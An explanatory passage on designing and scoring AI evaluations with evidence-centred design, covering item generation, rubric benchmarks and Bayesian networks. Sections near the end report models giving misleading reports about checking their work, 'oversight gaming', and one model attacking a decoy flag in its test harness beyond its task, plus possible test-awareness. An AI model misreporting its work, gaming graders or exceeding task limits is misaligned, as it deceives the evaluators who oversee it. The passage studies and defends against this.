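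Automatic item generation takes this idea further. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise its vocabulary. An item model is a template that yields many items. Radicals are features that change an item's difficulty, and incidentals are features that shouldn't. Isomorphs are items that differ only in incidentals, so designers intend them to be interchangeable.

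In word problems about subtraction, the need to borrow is a radical, while the objects in the story are incidentals. "Ana has 52 marbles and loses 38" and "Ben has 63 apples and sells 47" are isomorphs, so a teacher could give one each to pupils at neighbouring desks. But calling a feature incidental is a hypothesis. If half the class doesn't know the word "marbles", the first problem will be harder.

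### Predicting difficulty from features

The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer set out in 1973, turns a list of radicals into predictions. It treats the difficulty of an item as a weighted sum of its features:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b_i), where b_i = c + w₁q_i1 + w₂q_i2 + w₃q_i3

As in item response theory, θ is the test taker's ability, b_i is the difficulty of item i, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Each q is 1 if the item has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each weight w is how much its feature adds to the difficulty, and c is the difficulty of an item with none of the features.

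Suppose trials with pupils give c = −1.5 and weights of 1.2 for borrowing, 0.9 for borrowing across a zero and 0.4 for a third digit. The last column of the table shows the chance of success for a pupil with θ = 0.5.

| Problem | Borrowing | Across a zero | Third digit | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 88% |
| 52 − 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 69% |
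| 452 − 138 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 402 − 138 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 38% |

Before any pupil has tried 602 − 347, the teacher can now predict that it will also have a difficulty of 1.0. The designers can also use the weights to check their ideas. If the estimated weight for borrowing were close to zero, they would have been wrong to think that borrowing makes these problems hard.

Under the model, the listed features account for all the differences in difficulty. It would also give 302 − 299 a difficulty of 1.0, although a child can solve it by counting up from 299. Designers therefore still need to try out some of the generated items. Still, Peh and colleagues credit the psychologist Susan Embretson with showing in 1998 that design features can predict difficulty.

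### Demand scales for language models

Researchers at Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València apply a similar idea to AI in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Their method, summarised in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, is called AI Evaluation with Demand Levels (ADeLe). They rate each task from 0 to 5 on how much it requires of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and domain knowledge. A basic arithmetic problem gets a low rating for quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad-level proof gets a much higher one.

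They then measure how a model's success rate changes with the level of demand. Its score for an ability is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If a model solves most tasks at level 3 but few at level 4, its score lies between 3 and 4. The researchers profiled 15 models this way. The linear logistic test model, by contrast, gives each test taker a single ability score.

Researchers can predict whether a model will succeed at a new task by comparing its profile with the task's demands. These predictions were about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, better than those of traditional methods. Their usefulness depends on how often the model succeeds overall. If it solves 85 per cent of tasks, always predicting success will be right 85 per cent of the time. The scales may also be too short for much stronger models. If a model solves most tasks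 even at level 5, researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the level at which it would solve half of them.

The ratings also help explain conflicting results. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another because the second is much more demanding. Some tests of logical reasoning depend heavily on specialist knowledge, which a PADI designer would have listed as an additional attribute.

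### L2-Bench and its context variables

*L2-Bench*, which Oxford University Press and academic colleagues released in July 2026, is an example of an AI benchmark with a long list of task variables. Several of its parts resemble ECD models, but it is not an ECD benchmark, since its paper cites Messick on validity and does not cite Mislevy or ECD.

The designers divided lesson design into 12 competencies and 31 subcompetencies, and drew up 33 context variables to describe the situation in each task. The variables fall into five groups: the learners, the purpose of learning, the setting, the teacher and the available resources. They include the learners' age, the size of the class and access to the internet. About 56 per cent of the tasks describe the context fully, while the rest leave some or most of it out, as real requests from teachers often do.

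Experts wrote sample tasks and templates, language models drafted more, and experts revised and approved the results. The team worked in batches of at most 144 tasks so it could correct the templates between batches. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks.

Each task has a rubric with three layers of criteria: some specific to the task, some shared by all tasks for the same subcompetency, and some that apply across the benchmark. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for faults. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

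score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Negative results count as zero. In one published example, a learner who panics when speaking English asks why this happens.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains why speaking anxiety occurs | 8 |
| Offers ways to manage it | 7 |
| Shows understanding and empathy | 7 |
| Builds the learner's belief in their own ability | 5 |
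| Helps the learner manage their own learning | 4 |
| Uses language suited to the learner's level | 9 |

These add up to 40. A response that misses only the two worth 5 and 4 scores 31/40, or 78 per cent. If it is also culturally insensitive, which has a weight of −10, it scores 21/40, or 53 per cent.

The context variables affect the scoring as well as the tasks. Suitability for the learner's age has a weight of 10 for primary pupils, 5 for secondary pupils and 2 for adults. A designer who changes the age in a task must therefore update the rubric.

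To check the tasks, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated 474 of them. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 4.42 for the tasks' authenticity and 4.18 for the adequacy of the criteria. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble real work. The evidence for the reference answers is weaker, because in a blind comparison practitioners preferred them to answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 51.3 per cent of the time.

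Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the nine models tested, with 85.5 per cent, followed by GPT 5.4 with 84.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 83.4. On a "hard" set of 267 tasks, the three scored between 69.9 and 73.4 per cent. Some of that drop is due to selection, because the team chose the tasks on which all three had scored below 80 per cent.

The context variables should also help identify settings in which a model performs worse. Qwen3 32B, a small model, scored 50.9 per cent on tasks set in poorly resourced schools and 58.1 per cent on those set in well-resourced ones. GPT 5.4, by contrast, scored slightly higher on the tasks set in poorly resourced schools. But these make up only 3.9 per cent of the benchmark, or about 39 tasks, and they may differ from the others in more than resources. To isolate the effect of resources, the designers would need pairs of tasks that differ only in how well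 resourced the school is.

### Generating questions from professional guidelines

Many fields have written advice for practitioners but no bank of exam questions. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) turned such advice into questions about teaching, diet and caring for stroke patients. Their sources included the official dietary guidelines for Americans.

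1. A language model extracts recommended practices from the text, and experts check them. After further filtering, 36 practices remained for teaching, 55 for diet and 52 for caregiving.
2. A language model writes short scenarios in which someone fails to follow a practice, without naming it. A lecturer might take weeks to return marked work, for example.
3. Each scenario becomes a multiple-choice question, with other practices from the same field as the wrong options.
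4. Each question gets four versions, one for each of four levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which orders learning goals from simple recall to more complex thinking.

This produced about 5,000 scenarios and 20,000 questions per field. The four versions have fixed wordings. "Remember" asks which practice the person violated, "Understand" which one explains the problem, "Apply" which one to use next time, and "Analyze" which one fits better than the others. Three experts reviewed 50 scenarios from each field and found 96 per cent acceptable.

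The level in the taxonomy was supposed to work as a radical. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave 2,400 questions from each field to eight models. Their statistical analysis, which resembles the linear logistic test model, has terms for the AI model, the level and the practice. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Level | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 71% | 66% | 71% |
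| Understand | 61% | 60% | 73% |
| Apply | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Analyze | 88% | 61% | 84% |

In teaching and caregiving, the supposedly most demanding level was the easiest for the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not follow the hierarchy expected of human learners. But they compare the models with the order the taxonomy assumes, not with people's scores on the same questions. The wording may also have made the "Analyze" questions easier, because their options add the pros and cons of each practice, which could give away the answer. Designers who want to measure a radical's effect should change as little else as possible.

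### When incidentals affect a model's score

Peh and colleagues found that some radicals did not affect a model's performance, but an incidental did. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant. Because a candidate could copy the assistant's answer, they gave draft tasks to the model alone to see how well it would do.

Several familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect. The model got a multi-step calculation right in all five runs and noticed two conflicting figures in all ten. One task relied on the model making a mistake that a careful person would correct. The designers added six facts to fill gaps in the materials. These additions did not affect the human part of the task and should have made no difference, but the model then made the mistake in 4 out of 10 runs instead of 9 out of 10. When it received the same material in pieces, it still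 made the mistake every time. Most conditions had only five or ten runs, so the size of the drop from 9 to 4 is uncertain.

Names and numbers can also affect models' scores. In the bAbI deduction items, the animal in the answer should have been an incidental but was not. Peh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Iman Mirzadeh and others turned grade-school mathematics problems into templates and found that models' scores varied when only the names and numbers changed. Those models are now old, so evaluators need to measure the effect again on current ones.

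Peh and colleagues conclude that designers must test every variant with the model, not just one per template. A practical version of this advice for ordinary AI evaluations is to run several isomorphs of each task and report the spread as well as the average. Suppose an agent solves five isomorphs in 9, 8, 9, 4 and 9 out of 10 runs. Its average is 78 per cent, but an evaluator who had written only the fourth would have reported 40 per cent, and repeating that version a hundred times would not have revealed that it was unrepresentative.

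### Protection against memorised answers

Generated variants protect against memorised answers only if the correct answer changes. A model that has memorised "14" as the answer to a problem about 52 marbles will still be right if the marbles become apples, but wrong if the numbers become 63 and 47. All four versions of each of Chen and colleagues' questions point to the same practice, so a model that has memorised the practice behind a scenario could get all four right.

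A model can still learn the template even when the answer changes between variants. If thousands of variants are public, it may learn a shortcut that works for the whole family but not for other tasks.

*L2-Bench* has three defences against memorisation. Its tasks combine context variables in new ways, its files contain a unique string that lets developers exclude them from training data, and its team keeps some tasks of the same kind secret. The team has not yet reported whether these defences work. The secret tasks should help most, because a model that has memorised the public tasks should score higher on them than on the secret ones.

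Evaluators can use isomorphs in a similar way to tell memorisation from sensitivity to wording, by comparing a model's score on a published task with its scores on several new variants. If the model does much better on the published task than on any of the variants, it has probably seen that task before. If its scores on the variants also differ widely, surface details are affecting its performance.

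### The task model in the fault-diagnosis example

Every task in the software company's test has a Python program that the agent has not seen, exactly one fault, and a report of what went wrong. The work product is a log of the agent's actions and a written diagnosis that locates the fault and explains its cause. The company varies the following features.

| Task model variable | Values | Purpose |
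|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | About 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 lines | Radical |
| Distance from symptom to cause | Same function, same file or another file | Radical |
| Quality of the report | Exact error message or a user's vague complaint | Radical |
| Type of fault | Wrong condition, mishandled data, wrong setting or bad timing | Covers the faults that engineers meet |
| Demand on tools | Low: relevant code and log lines supplied; high: the agent must find them | Separates "diagnosing faults" from "using tools" |
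| Subject and names | Shop, library or booking system, with matching names in the code | Intended incidental |

The demand on tools matters most for interpreting failures. If the agent succeeds when it is given the relevant code and log lines but fails when it must find them, the company has reason to suspect the agent's use of tools. To make this comparison fair, the company writes some tasks in pairs that differ only in their demand on tools.

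Engineers create the tasks by putting real faults from the company's records back into private programs. The faults are therefore realistic, and the company knows the cause of each one. The engineers also remove the version history so that the agent can't look up the original repair and report it as its own diagnosis.

For some tasks, the company makes three versions that differ only in subject and names. If the agent diagnoses a fault in the shop program but misses the same fault in the library program, the company will have to treat the subject as a source of error and include more subjects in the test.

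## Rules for scoring complex work

When the coding agent finishes one of these tasks, the company has a log and a written diagnosis. It can't score them until evidence rules turn them into observables. A multiple-choice answer usually yields one observable, right or wrong, but half an hour of an agent's work could yield dozens. Designers have to decide which are evidence of something they want to know.

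### Several observables from one piece of work

Mislevy and colleagues give the example of MashpeeQuest, an online task about the Mashpee Wampanoag, a Native American group in Massachusetts that wanted federal recognition as a tribe. Students read web pages with conflicting evidence, take a position and defend it. Each student's work yields three observables.

| Observable | Who or what scores it | Attribute it is evidence of |
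|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Software counts the pages the student opened | Using multiple sources |
| Time per source | Software times each visit | Using multiple sources |
| Comparison across sources | People rate how well the student discusses the pages' coherence and credibility | Using multiple sources; evaluating sources |

The number of sources would be poor evidence by itself, because a student could click through every page without reading any. Timing the visits helps catch this, but a page can stay open while the student does something else.

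Choosing a scoring rule is separate from choosing who or what applies it. When machines began to score answer sheets in the 1940s, testing became far cheaper, but an answer was still marked correct if it matched the key. Similarly, having a language model apply a rubric won't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things.

### The dental hygiene simulation

The prototype licensing test for dental hygienists was a computer simulation for the Dental Interactive Simulations Corporation (DISC). In *A Cognitive Task Analysis, With Implications for Designing a Simulation-Based Performance Assessment*, Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues (1998) argue that designers must lay the foundation for scoring long before a simulator is complete. They cite Don Melnick, who directed a similar project for American doctors and was amazed that so many complex testing simulations had no scoring system.

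The DISC team therefore started by studying hygienists. Cameron, Beemsterboer and colleagues (2000), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis for Dental Hygiene*, describe the steps.

1. The team mapped the tasks and knowledge that matter in dental hygiene.
2. It used the map to identify broad kinds of behaviour that would probably differ between experts and novices.
3. It wrote nine cases on paper that it expected expert, competent and novice hygienists to solve differently.
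4. It interviewed 31 students and practitioners to record how they solved the cases.
5. It searched the transcripts for "performance features" that distinguished the interviewees by expertise.

The features fell into nine categories, including gathering and using information, investigating hypotheses, ethics, and treatment planning. They were more detailed than the behaviours the team had listed in advance, and they came from what hygienists did with actual cases. But the sample was small, at 31 people, and a feature that separates experts from novices in an interview about a paper case may not separate them on a screen.

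The designers then turned the features into observables. For the part of the test in which the hygienist assesses a new patient, they chose five:

- adapting to the constraints of the situation
- collecting essential information
- taking an adequate history
- carrying out adequate examination procedures
- addressing the patient's chief complaint

Each observable has a general "proto-rule" that applies to every patient, and test developers adapt it to each case. For example, the proto-rule for examinations concerns how good the examinee's reasons for choosing the procedures were. If a virtual patient has bleeding gums, the case-specific rule might require the examinee to measure the pockets between gums and teeth. Because the case-specific rules for an observable all come from the same proto-rule, scores on different patients can count as evidence about the same skill.

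The need for evidence also shaped the simulator. A log of actions shows that an examinee ordered an X-ray but not what they suspected, and hygienists at work rarely state their hypotheses. The designers therefore specified that the simulator must let examinees state hypotheses, link them to what they have noticed, and justify their actions. After assessing a patient, examinees also fill in a summary form similar to a common insurance form. Explaining their reasoning makes the simulation less like ordinary work, but Mislevy and colleagues prioritize evidence about the targeted skills over authenticity. Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues (2001) presented the prototype's scoring models three years after the first report.

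### Five kinds of rule for AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents can choose from several kinds of rule, and each leaves open a different alternative explanation of a good score.

| Kind of rule | What it examines | Another explanation of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Files, records or settings after the agent stops | The agent reached that state by luck or by a forbidden route, or damaged something the check ignores |
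| Hidden tests | How the agent's program behaves on inputs the agent has not seen | The tests miss the cases in which the program fails, or the agent found the tests |
| Analysis of the sequence of actions | The log | The agent went through the usual steps without using what it found |
| Expert rubric | The finished work, read by a specialist | The work mentions everything on the list but is too long or muddled to use |
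| Language model as judge | The finished work, read by a model | The work is persuasive rather than correct, or the judge makes the same mistake as the agent |

Tests for people can have the same weaknesses. ETS worked on software that checked whether an architecture candidate's floor plan left enough room for a wheelchair to get from the door to behind the desk. A candidate who drew hardly any furniture would pass this check. Hidden tests usually check more than one thing, but an agent could pass all six tests for the APEX-SWE upload task with invented records.

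The order of people's actions can reveal expertise that isn't visible in a list of those actions. Mislevy and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Stevens, Lopo and Wang, who trained neural networks to tell experts' diagnoses from novices'. The networks did better when the researchers gave them pairs of tests in the order people had requested them, rather than only a list of the tests. Experts were better at using one result to choose the next test.

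A complex task may have many good sequences of steps. Lajoie, Azevedo and Fleiszer (1998), in *Cognitive Tools for Assessment and Learning in a High Information Flow Environment*, found that expert nurses in a surgical intensive care unit reached the same decisions through very different sequences. A scoring rule based on one nurse's sequence would have given the others lower scores. An AI agent's sequence may be even more unusual, so scoring whether the agent obtained the information it needed is usually safer than scoring whether it followed a particular order.

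Evaluators should also be wary of treating an agent's account of its work as evidence of what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, for example about whether they had checked their work. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A judge that reads only the final report may give credit for checks that never happened, because it can't look for them in the log.

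A judge's prompt is part of the evidence rule. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* therefore treats the prompt for an automatic essay scorer as something designers must defend. They need evidence that the scores agree with human experts' scores, and they should check whether rewording the prompt changes the scores. If it does, the wording is a source of measurement error.

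A judge's score also depends on how much of the work it can read. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate AI research, uses a rubric that divides each replication into separate requirements. For each requirement, the judge receives the research paper, the rubric and the agent's submission. Submissions are often too long for the judge to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It could therefore miss mistakes in the other files.

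Grading one PaperBench submission with o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the judge cost about $66, much less than paying an expert. PaperBench also compared several models as judges on a separate test, JudgeEval. Evaluators who switch to a newer judge need to repeat such a comparison, because the new judge may apply the same rubric differently.

### HealthBench and the length of answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to score answers to health questions. *Introducing HealthBench* says the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. The Decoder reports 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. A single answer can provide evidence about several qualities. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate escalation, which includes telling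 people when to seek care.

HealthBench launched with GPT-4.1 as its grader. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1's judgments agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could grade answers accurately against individual criteria, but not that the criteria together reward the best answers.

A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, so a model can raise its score by adding material that patients don't need. Better grading wouldn't solve this, because the long answer does meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore changed the scoring rule so that answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose 2.99 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 extra characters, and shorter ones gain points at a corresponding rate. The models' prompts don't mention the penalty.

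The HealthBench scores below come from the GPT-6 Astra system card, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September 2026 after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation of Astra.

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
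| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.8 points before the adjustment, but Astra leads by 1.3 afterwards. The answers are the same, so the ranking changed only because of the evidence rule. The new rule is crude because it penalises a long answer even when the patient needed every sentence.

OpenAI thinks frontier models are approaching the highest score that noise in HealthBench allows, and recommends measuring further progress with a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional. The new benchmark covers clinicians' own uses of ChatGPT, such as advice on patient care, writing and research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics for each example, according to *HealthBench Professional*.

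GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on the benchmark after adjustment for length, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the benchmark came out earlier in 2026, answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. One possible reason for the models' higher scores, besides better medical judgment, is that doctors leave out points they expect a colleague to know, while a rubric gives credit only for what is written.

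The scores also don't measure how often a model answers ordinary questions well. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that physicians were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models in about a third of the examples, and that the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, although it picked examples that were difficult for those models.

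### Agents that satisfy the checker

An agent may earn a good score by satisfying the checker without doing the task. People often call this cheating, and the agent may have broken an instruction, but the evidence rule has also failed, because it gives the same score to work that demonstrates the ability and work that doesn't. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result.

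A test in the GPT-6 Astra system card shows how changing the scoring rule can help. In ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, an agent must break into a target system and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. If the score depends only on whether the agent found a flag, an agent that takes one from the surrounding test software will look as capable as one that broke into the target.

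OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag as a decoy in the evaluation harness, outside the target. It recorded attacks on the decoy separately from solutions to the assigned problem. Without production safeguards and at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy 55.4 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3 per cent of the time.

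Two observables let evaluators distinguish solving the problem from bypassing it. The decoy also provides evidence about a different attribute, whether the model stays within the limits of its task. However, OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult problems, so the absence of attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

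### The scoring step in the fault-diagnosis example

Before the agent starts, engineers record where the fault is, what causes it and which pieces of information a diagnosis requires. The software company saves the agent's written diagnosis as the last entry in the agent's log and scores two observables from each log.

| Observable | Rule | Attribute it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 1 if the diagnosis gives the recorded location and cause, otherwise 0 | Diagnosing faults, and also using tools when the agent has to find the information itself |
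| Information obtained | 1 if the agent's commands returned every item on the list before it gave its diagnosis, otherwise 0 | Using tools |

Two engineers score each diagnosis independently, without seeing the rest of the log, so that the amount of activity in it doesn't sway them. Software checks the log for the listed information. It ignores the order of the commands, and a failed command doesn't count against an agent that gets the information another way. On tasks that supply the relevant code and log lines, the company scores only the diagnosis.

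In one task, a shop's checkout crashes for some customers. The fault is in another file, where the address lookup function wrongly returns nothing if the customer has no postcode. The log shows that the agent read this function and found a customer record without a postcode, which are the two items on the list. But the agent blames the checkout code because it can't handle a missing address.

The engineers disagree about the score. One would accept the diagnosis, because a repair to the checkout code would stop the crash. The other points out that the program's invoice code uses the same lookup function, so invoices would still have no address. They settle the disagreement by adding to the general rule that a different location counts as correct only if a repair there would prevent every failure that the recorded cause produces. They then use the new wording to recheck the diagnoses they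 have already scored.

Under the revised rule, the agent scores 0 for the diagnosis and 1 for the information. It had the information it needed but identified the wrong code as the cause, so the failure is evidence of weak diagnosis rather than poor tool use.

If the agent instead made a correct diagnosis without the listed information, the engineers would go back to the log. The agent may have guessed, found a copy of the answer, or worked out the cause from clues the engineers had not thought to list. In the last case, they would need to correct the list.

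## Combining evidence across tasks with Bayesian networks

Once the software company has scored its agent's logs, it has a list of ones and zeros. Most of its tasks require both diagnosis and tool use, so a total score can't separate failures of diagnosis from failures of tool use. Standard item response theory can't either, because it assumes a single trait, as *Beyond Scores* (2026) points out. ECD designers often choose a Bayesian network as the measurement model for tests like this because it can represent several attributes at once and let each task depend on any combination of them.

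### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The company's simplest network has four variables. D is whether the agent can diagnose faults, and T is whether it can use tools. M is the result of one main task, in which the agent must find and explain a fault. C is the result of a tool-only check, in which the agent must fetch a particular log entry. The company observes M and C and wants to infer D and T.

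An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Arrows run from D and T to M, because the main task requires both skills. An arrow also runs from T to C, but none runs from D to C, because fetching a log entry involves no diagnosis.

The tables, called conditional probability tables, give the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. No arrows point to D or T, so their tables contain only the company's belief before testing, called the prior.

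| Variable | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| D: can diagnose faults | Nothing | 0.5 |
| T: can use tools | Nothing | 0.8 |
| M: passes the main task | D and T | 0.9 with both skills, 0.2 otherwise |
| C: passes the tool check | T | 0.95 with the skill, 0.3 without |

Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values:

P(D, T, M, C) = P(D) × P(T) × P(M | D, T) × P(C | T)

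This is the factorised joint distribution. It works because each missing arrow is an assumption that, once the variables in between are known, knowing one variable doesn't help the company predict the other. Without these assumptions, the company would need a probability for each of the more than one million possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no variables. If the variables are two skills and eighteen tasks that each depend on both skills, the network needs only 74 probabilities.

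### How a pass can lower belief in a skill

Suppose the agent fails the main task and then passes the tool check. To update its beliefs, the company lists the four possible combinations of skills. It multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the chance that an agent with those skills would fail the main task and by the chance that it would pass the tool check.

| Diagnoses faults | Uses tools | Prior | After failing the main task | After passing the tool check |
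|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.040 | 0.040 × 0.95 = 0.038 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.080 × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.320 | 0.320 × 0.95 = 0.304 |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.080 × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.520 | 0.390 |

Dividing by the column total turns the products back into probabilities. After the failure, the probability that the agent can diagnose faults is (0.040 + 0.080) / 0.520 = 0.23, down from 0.5. After the tool check, it is (0.038 + 0.024) / 0.390 = 0.16.

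Passing the tool check lowers the company's belief in the agent's diagnosis because the earlier failure had two possible causes, poor diagnosis and poor tool use. The failure cut belief in tool use from 0.8 to 0.69, and the pass raised it to 0.88. That made poor tool use a less likely explanation for the failure and poor diagnosis a more likely one. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If the agent had failed the tool check instead, belief in its diagnosis would have risen from 0.23 to 0.45, because poor tool use would have been a more likely explanation for the earlier failure.

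The two results average 50 per cent. An agent that passed the main task and failed the tool check would have the same average, but the network would give a probability of 0.64, instead of 0.16, that it can diagnose faults.

The direction of the update depends on the assumption that the two skills are independent. Suppose that 96 per cent of agents that can diagnose faults can also use tools, compared with 64 per cent of agents that cannot. The priors are still 0.5 for diagnosis and 0.8 for tool use. Failing the main task now lowers the probability that the agent can diagnose faults to 0.14, and passing the tool check raises it slightly, to 0.15. The pass still makes poor diagnosis a more likely explanation for the failure, but it also suggests that the agent is generally capable, and here the second effect is slightly stronger. This matters for AI, where Zhu found that scores on every pair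 of benchmarks were positively correlated.

### Combining skills and avoiding double counting

The main task's table is conjunctive, so success normally requires every skill. In a compensatory table, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. For example, an agent with poor search skills could still diagnose a fault in a 1,000-line program by reading all of it, but this would rarely work with 50,000 lines. The company might therefore give agents with only the diagnosis skill a 0.6 chance of success on small programs and 0.2 on large ones. If it used the conjunctive table for small programs too, it would overestimate the tool skills of agents that had passed by reading everything.

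The network also assumes that M and C are unrelated once the skills are known. This is reasonable for observables from separate tasks but less so for two from the same log, because a misleading fault report could spoil both the search for information and the diagnosis.

Treating related results as independent counts some evidence twice. In an extreme case, the company might enter two engineers' scores for the same failed diagnosis as if they were two failures. Belief in diagnosis would then fall to 0.18 instead of 0.23, even though the second score added no new information. One remedy is to draw an arrow from "information obtained" to "diagnosis correct", so that the probabilities in the second variable's table depend on the first. Another is to add a variable for each task's peculiarities, with arrows to every observable from that task.

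### HYDRIVE, the aircraft troubleshooting tutor

HYDRIVE, one of the simulations ECD's developers had in mind, used a Bayesian network to follow trainees as they looked for faults in the F-15 fighter's hydraulics. *The Role of Probability-Based Inference in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Mislevy and Gitomer, 1995) describes how it worked. Each problem began with a video of a pilot reporting a malfunction, such as rudders that did not move during preflight checks. The trainee then inspected, operated or replaced components.

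Trainees could take almost any route through a problem, so there were no fixed questions to score. Instead, about 25 rules sorted their actions into a few categories. "Space-splitting" rules out a large part of the system with one test. "Serial elimination" checks neighbouring components one at a time. "Remove and replace" means swapping a part to see whether that helps, which is useful but inefficient. Other actions were redundant or irrelevant.

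The simplest update in HYDRIVE concerned one attribute, strategic knowledge, which had four levels. In this example, the trainee knows the aircraft well. The problem is too close to solved for space-splitting to be possible, so serial elimination is the best strategy.

| Strategic knowledge | Prior | Chance of serial elimination | Belief after observing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
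| Good | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Okay | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The full network had several layers. Arrows ran from overall proficiency to knowledge of systems, strategies and procedures, from there to narrower skills such as understanding the landing gear, and from those skills to the trainee's actions. The upper layers let evidence about one skill affect belief in related skills, as in the version of the company's network where the two skills are correlated.

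Mislevy and Gitomer follow a trainee who makes three poor moves on a problem with the canopy. These lower belief in the trainee's skill at serial elimination and in all three kinds of system knowledge involved, because a weakness in any of them could explain the mistakes. The trainee then makes three good moves on a landing gear problem. These raise belief in the trainee's strategic skill, so weak knowledge of the canopy, mechanical or hydraulic systems becomes the most plausible explanation for the earlier mistakes. An instructor would now teach those systems rather than strategy.

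The HYDRIVE team had no large set of solutions from known experts and novices, so it set the first probability tables using instructors' judgments and interviews in which technicians talked through problems. It then checked that simulated trainees produced sensible results. Later it recorded forty students working through ten problems each and could use those recordings to improve the tables.

A simple way to revise a table is to treat the experts' estimate as if it came from earlier trials. Suppose the company's engineers are as sure of the 0.9 in the main task's table as they would be after seeing 18 passes in 20 attempts. They then see 21 passes in 30 attempts by agents they are confident have both skills. The new estimate is (18 + 21) / (20 + 30) = 0.78. With this estimate, one failure would reduce belief in diagnosis to 0.30 rather than 0.23, because skilled agents would fail more often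 than the engineers first estimated. In practice, nobody knows for certain which agents have which skills, so statistical software has to estimate the skills and the tables together.

Mislevy and Gitomer suggest testing a network by entering two-thirds of a student's actions, predicting the rest and comparing the predictions with what the student did. But, as Schum warned, a network covers only the possibilities built into it. The company's network doesn't include the possibility that an agent has memorised the repair, so it would count a memorised answer as skill. Mislevy and Gitomer recommend adding a catch-all state for unexpected patterns, or calculating how surprising the results are under the model.

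### Models as a population

The arithmetic of a Bayesian network is the same for a language model as for a trainee, but good numbers for the conditional probability tables are much harder to find for a language model. An exam board can try out questions on a sample of the pupils who will take the exam and use their results to set both the priors and the tables.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The models in use change far faster than human abilities do. Developers also choose a model's size, which strongly affects its score on most tasks, whereas people have no comparable design setting.

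Many models are also related, because they are modified copies of the same few originals. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much this reduces the information they provide. If n models come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated models. With 72 models in families of six and a correlation of 0.5, that is 72 / 3.5, or about 21 unrelated models.

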